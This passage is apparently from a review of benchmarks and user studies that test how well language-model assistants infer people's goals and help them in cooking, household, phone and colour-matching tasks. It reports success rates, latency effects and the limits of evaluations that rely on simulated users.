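*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma et al., 2026) gives its simulated users more independence. They plan for themselves, differ in skill and in how much they trust AI, and sometimes make mistakes or change plans on a hidden schedule. The assistant again sees images and can only talk. It must guide the user through a task in a cooking game, a simulated home, or a phone's settings menu, while noticing mistakes and inferring how skilled and trusting the user is.

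Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, with 53.5% of tasks completed in time, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 53.4%. Claude Opus 5.5's success rate varied widely by setting, at 89% for phone tasks, 57% for cooking tasks and 14% for household tasks. The main comparison has no unassisted baseline, so it doesn't show how much any of the assistants helped.

Those scores come from tests with a short, fixed delay before the assistant's advice arrives. Zheng and colleagues also ran the cooking and household tests with each model's real response time. In the simulated home, the user walks one metre every 1.2 seconds, so advice that takes five seconds arrives after the user has walked more than four metres. In the cooking game, Gemini 4 Argon's success rate fell from 61% to 33%, while Muse Glimmer, a smaller and faster model, stayed at just over 40%, the highest rate in that test.

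To check part of the method, 45 people each played the cooking game with three unnamed assistants and ranked them. The benchmark's automated score for the quality of advice agreed with people's preferences in 78.5% of comparisons between two assistants, compared with 50% expected by chance. The simulated users resembled people in how often they asked for guidance and in how they disagreed with advice, but they spoke to the assistant far more often. An assistant that relies on what the user says would have much less information with a quieter person.

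### Playing alongside a language model

People have also worked with such models as equals. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, May 2026) reports a study in which 27 people played a colour-matching game with agents run by language models. Four boxes show target colours, and the players have to match four other boxes to them using flowers and other materials. Some materials require an axe and others a pickaxe. Each player has only one of these tools, so neither can finish alone.

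The agent gets information about its surroundings from the game as text rather than images. It can move, use objects and talk to its partner. The target colours are visible, so the agent doesn't have to infer the goal, but it does have to find out what its partner has and intends to do.

Shaji and colleagues looked for five behaviours: taking the partner's perspective, planning around the partner, reflecting on one's own actions, reasoning about what the partner believes or wants, and asking for clarification. The models showed these behaviours consistently without special training, though their frequency varied with the model and the stage of the game. Participants liked that the agents stayed on task, explained their plans and took the initiative. They wanted faster responses and more human-like interaction.

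Language models also did the counting, and their agreement with human annotators ranged from "fair" to "substantial", so some of the counts may be unreliable. If these labels follow the usual scale, "fair" starts at 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An agent can also talk about its partner's intentions without acting on them usefully. To show that these behaviours help, an experiment would have to compare results with and without them.

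### From a correct guess to useful help

The tests differ in what the model had to work out and in whether anyone could react to it.

| Test | Model's input | What it had to work out | Partner | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues | images and text | which phone action the wearer wanted | recorded people | name a goal |
| Zhang and colleagues, construction game | images | which two objects belong together | simulated | direct a helper |
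| Zhang and colleagues, homes | text | which objects to move, and where | simulated, then 12 people | direct a helper |
| Wang and colleagues | images and text | the next step towards a stated goal | simulated | talk |
| Zheng and colleagues | images and text | the user's mistakes and needs | simulated; 45 people in the cooking game | talk |
| Shaji and colleagues | text | the partner's resources and plans | 27 people | act and talk |

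A recording can show whether a model recognises a person's goal, but not how the person would react to the model's help, because they have already finished acting. If the glasses had suggested a drawing tutorial, the benchmark score would be the same whether the person with the vase accepted it, ignored it, or became annoyed and took the glasses off.

In the construction game, a model could guess what the simulated person was doing more often than not and still fail to help. In a separate quiz, models saw a picture of part of the person's path and chose between two answers about what the person was doing. Gemini 3 Flash was right 68% of the time, but it produced no speedup as an assistant because its guesses kept changing. Part of the difference is that the assistant faced 28 possible goals instead of two options, but changing guesses would slow a helper even if its accuracy stayed at 68%.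 If the right object is to the left and the wrong one is to the right, a helper that guesses again before each step will take, on average, 68 steps left and 32 steps right out of every 100, for a net progress of 36. A helper that guessed once with the same accuracy and kept that guess would reach the right object at full speed in 68% of rounds. In the other rounds, it would need some way to notice its mistake.

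Simulated users can expose this kind of failure, since they keep moving while the assistant revises its guess. But the result depends heavily on which model simulates the user. Zheng and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in the cooking game with two versions of Gemini as the user. Before any training in the game, it guided one version to success in 33% of rounds and the other in 64%, apparently on the same 30 scenarios. This 31-point gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five leading commercial models in the same game.

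An assistant that scores poorly with a simulated user may still succeed with people. In the Habitat study, people adjusted to a robot that had often stalled with simulated partners. An assistant that gives vague advice may likewise do better with a person who can work out the missing details.

MindZero's household results are the best evidence here that tests with a simulated user can predict how much an assistant will help people, since each of the three models produced similar speedups for simulated users and for people. However, a simulated average can hide differences between tasks. In the trial with people, those who had the untrained model's guesses were 24% faster than alone on one of the four tasks but 18.5% slower on another.
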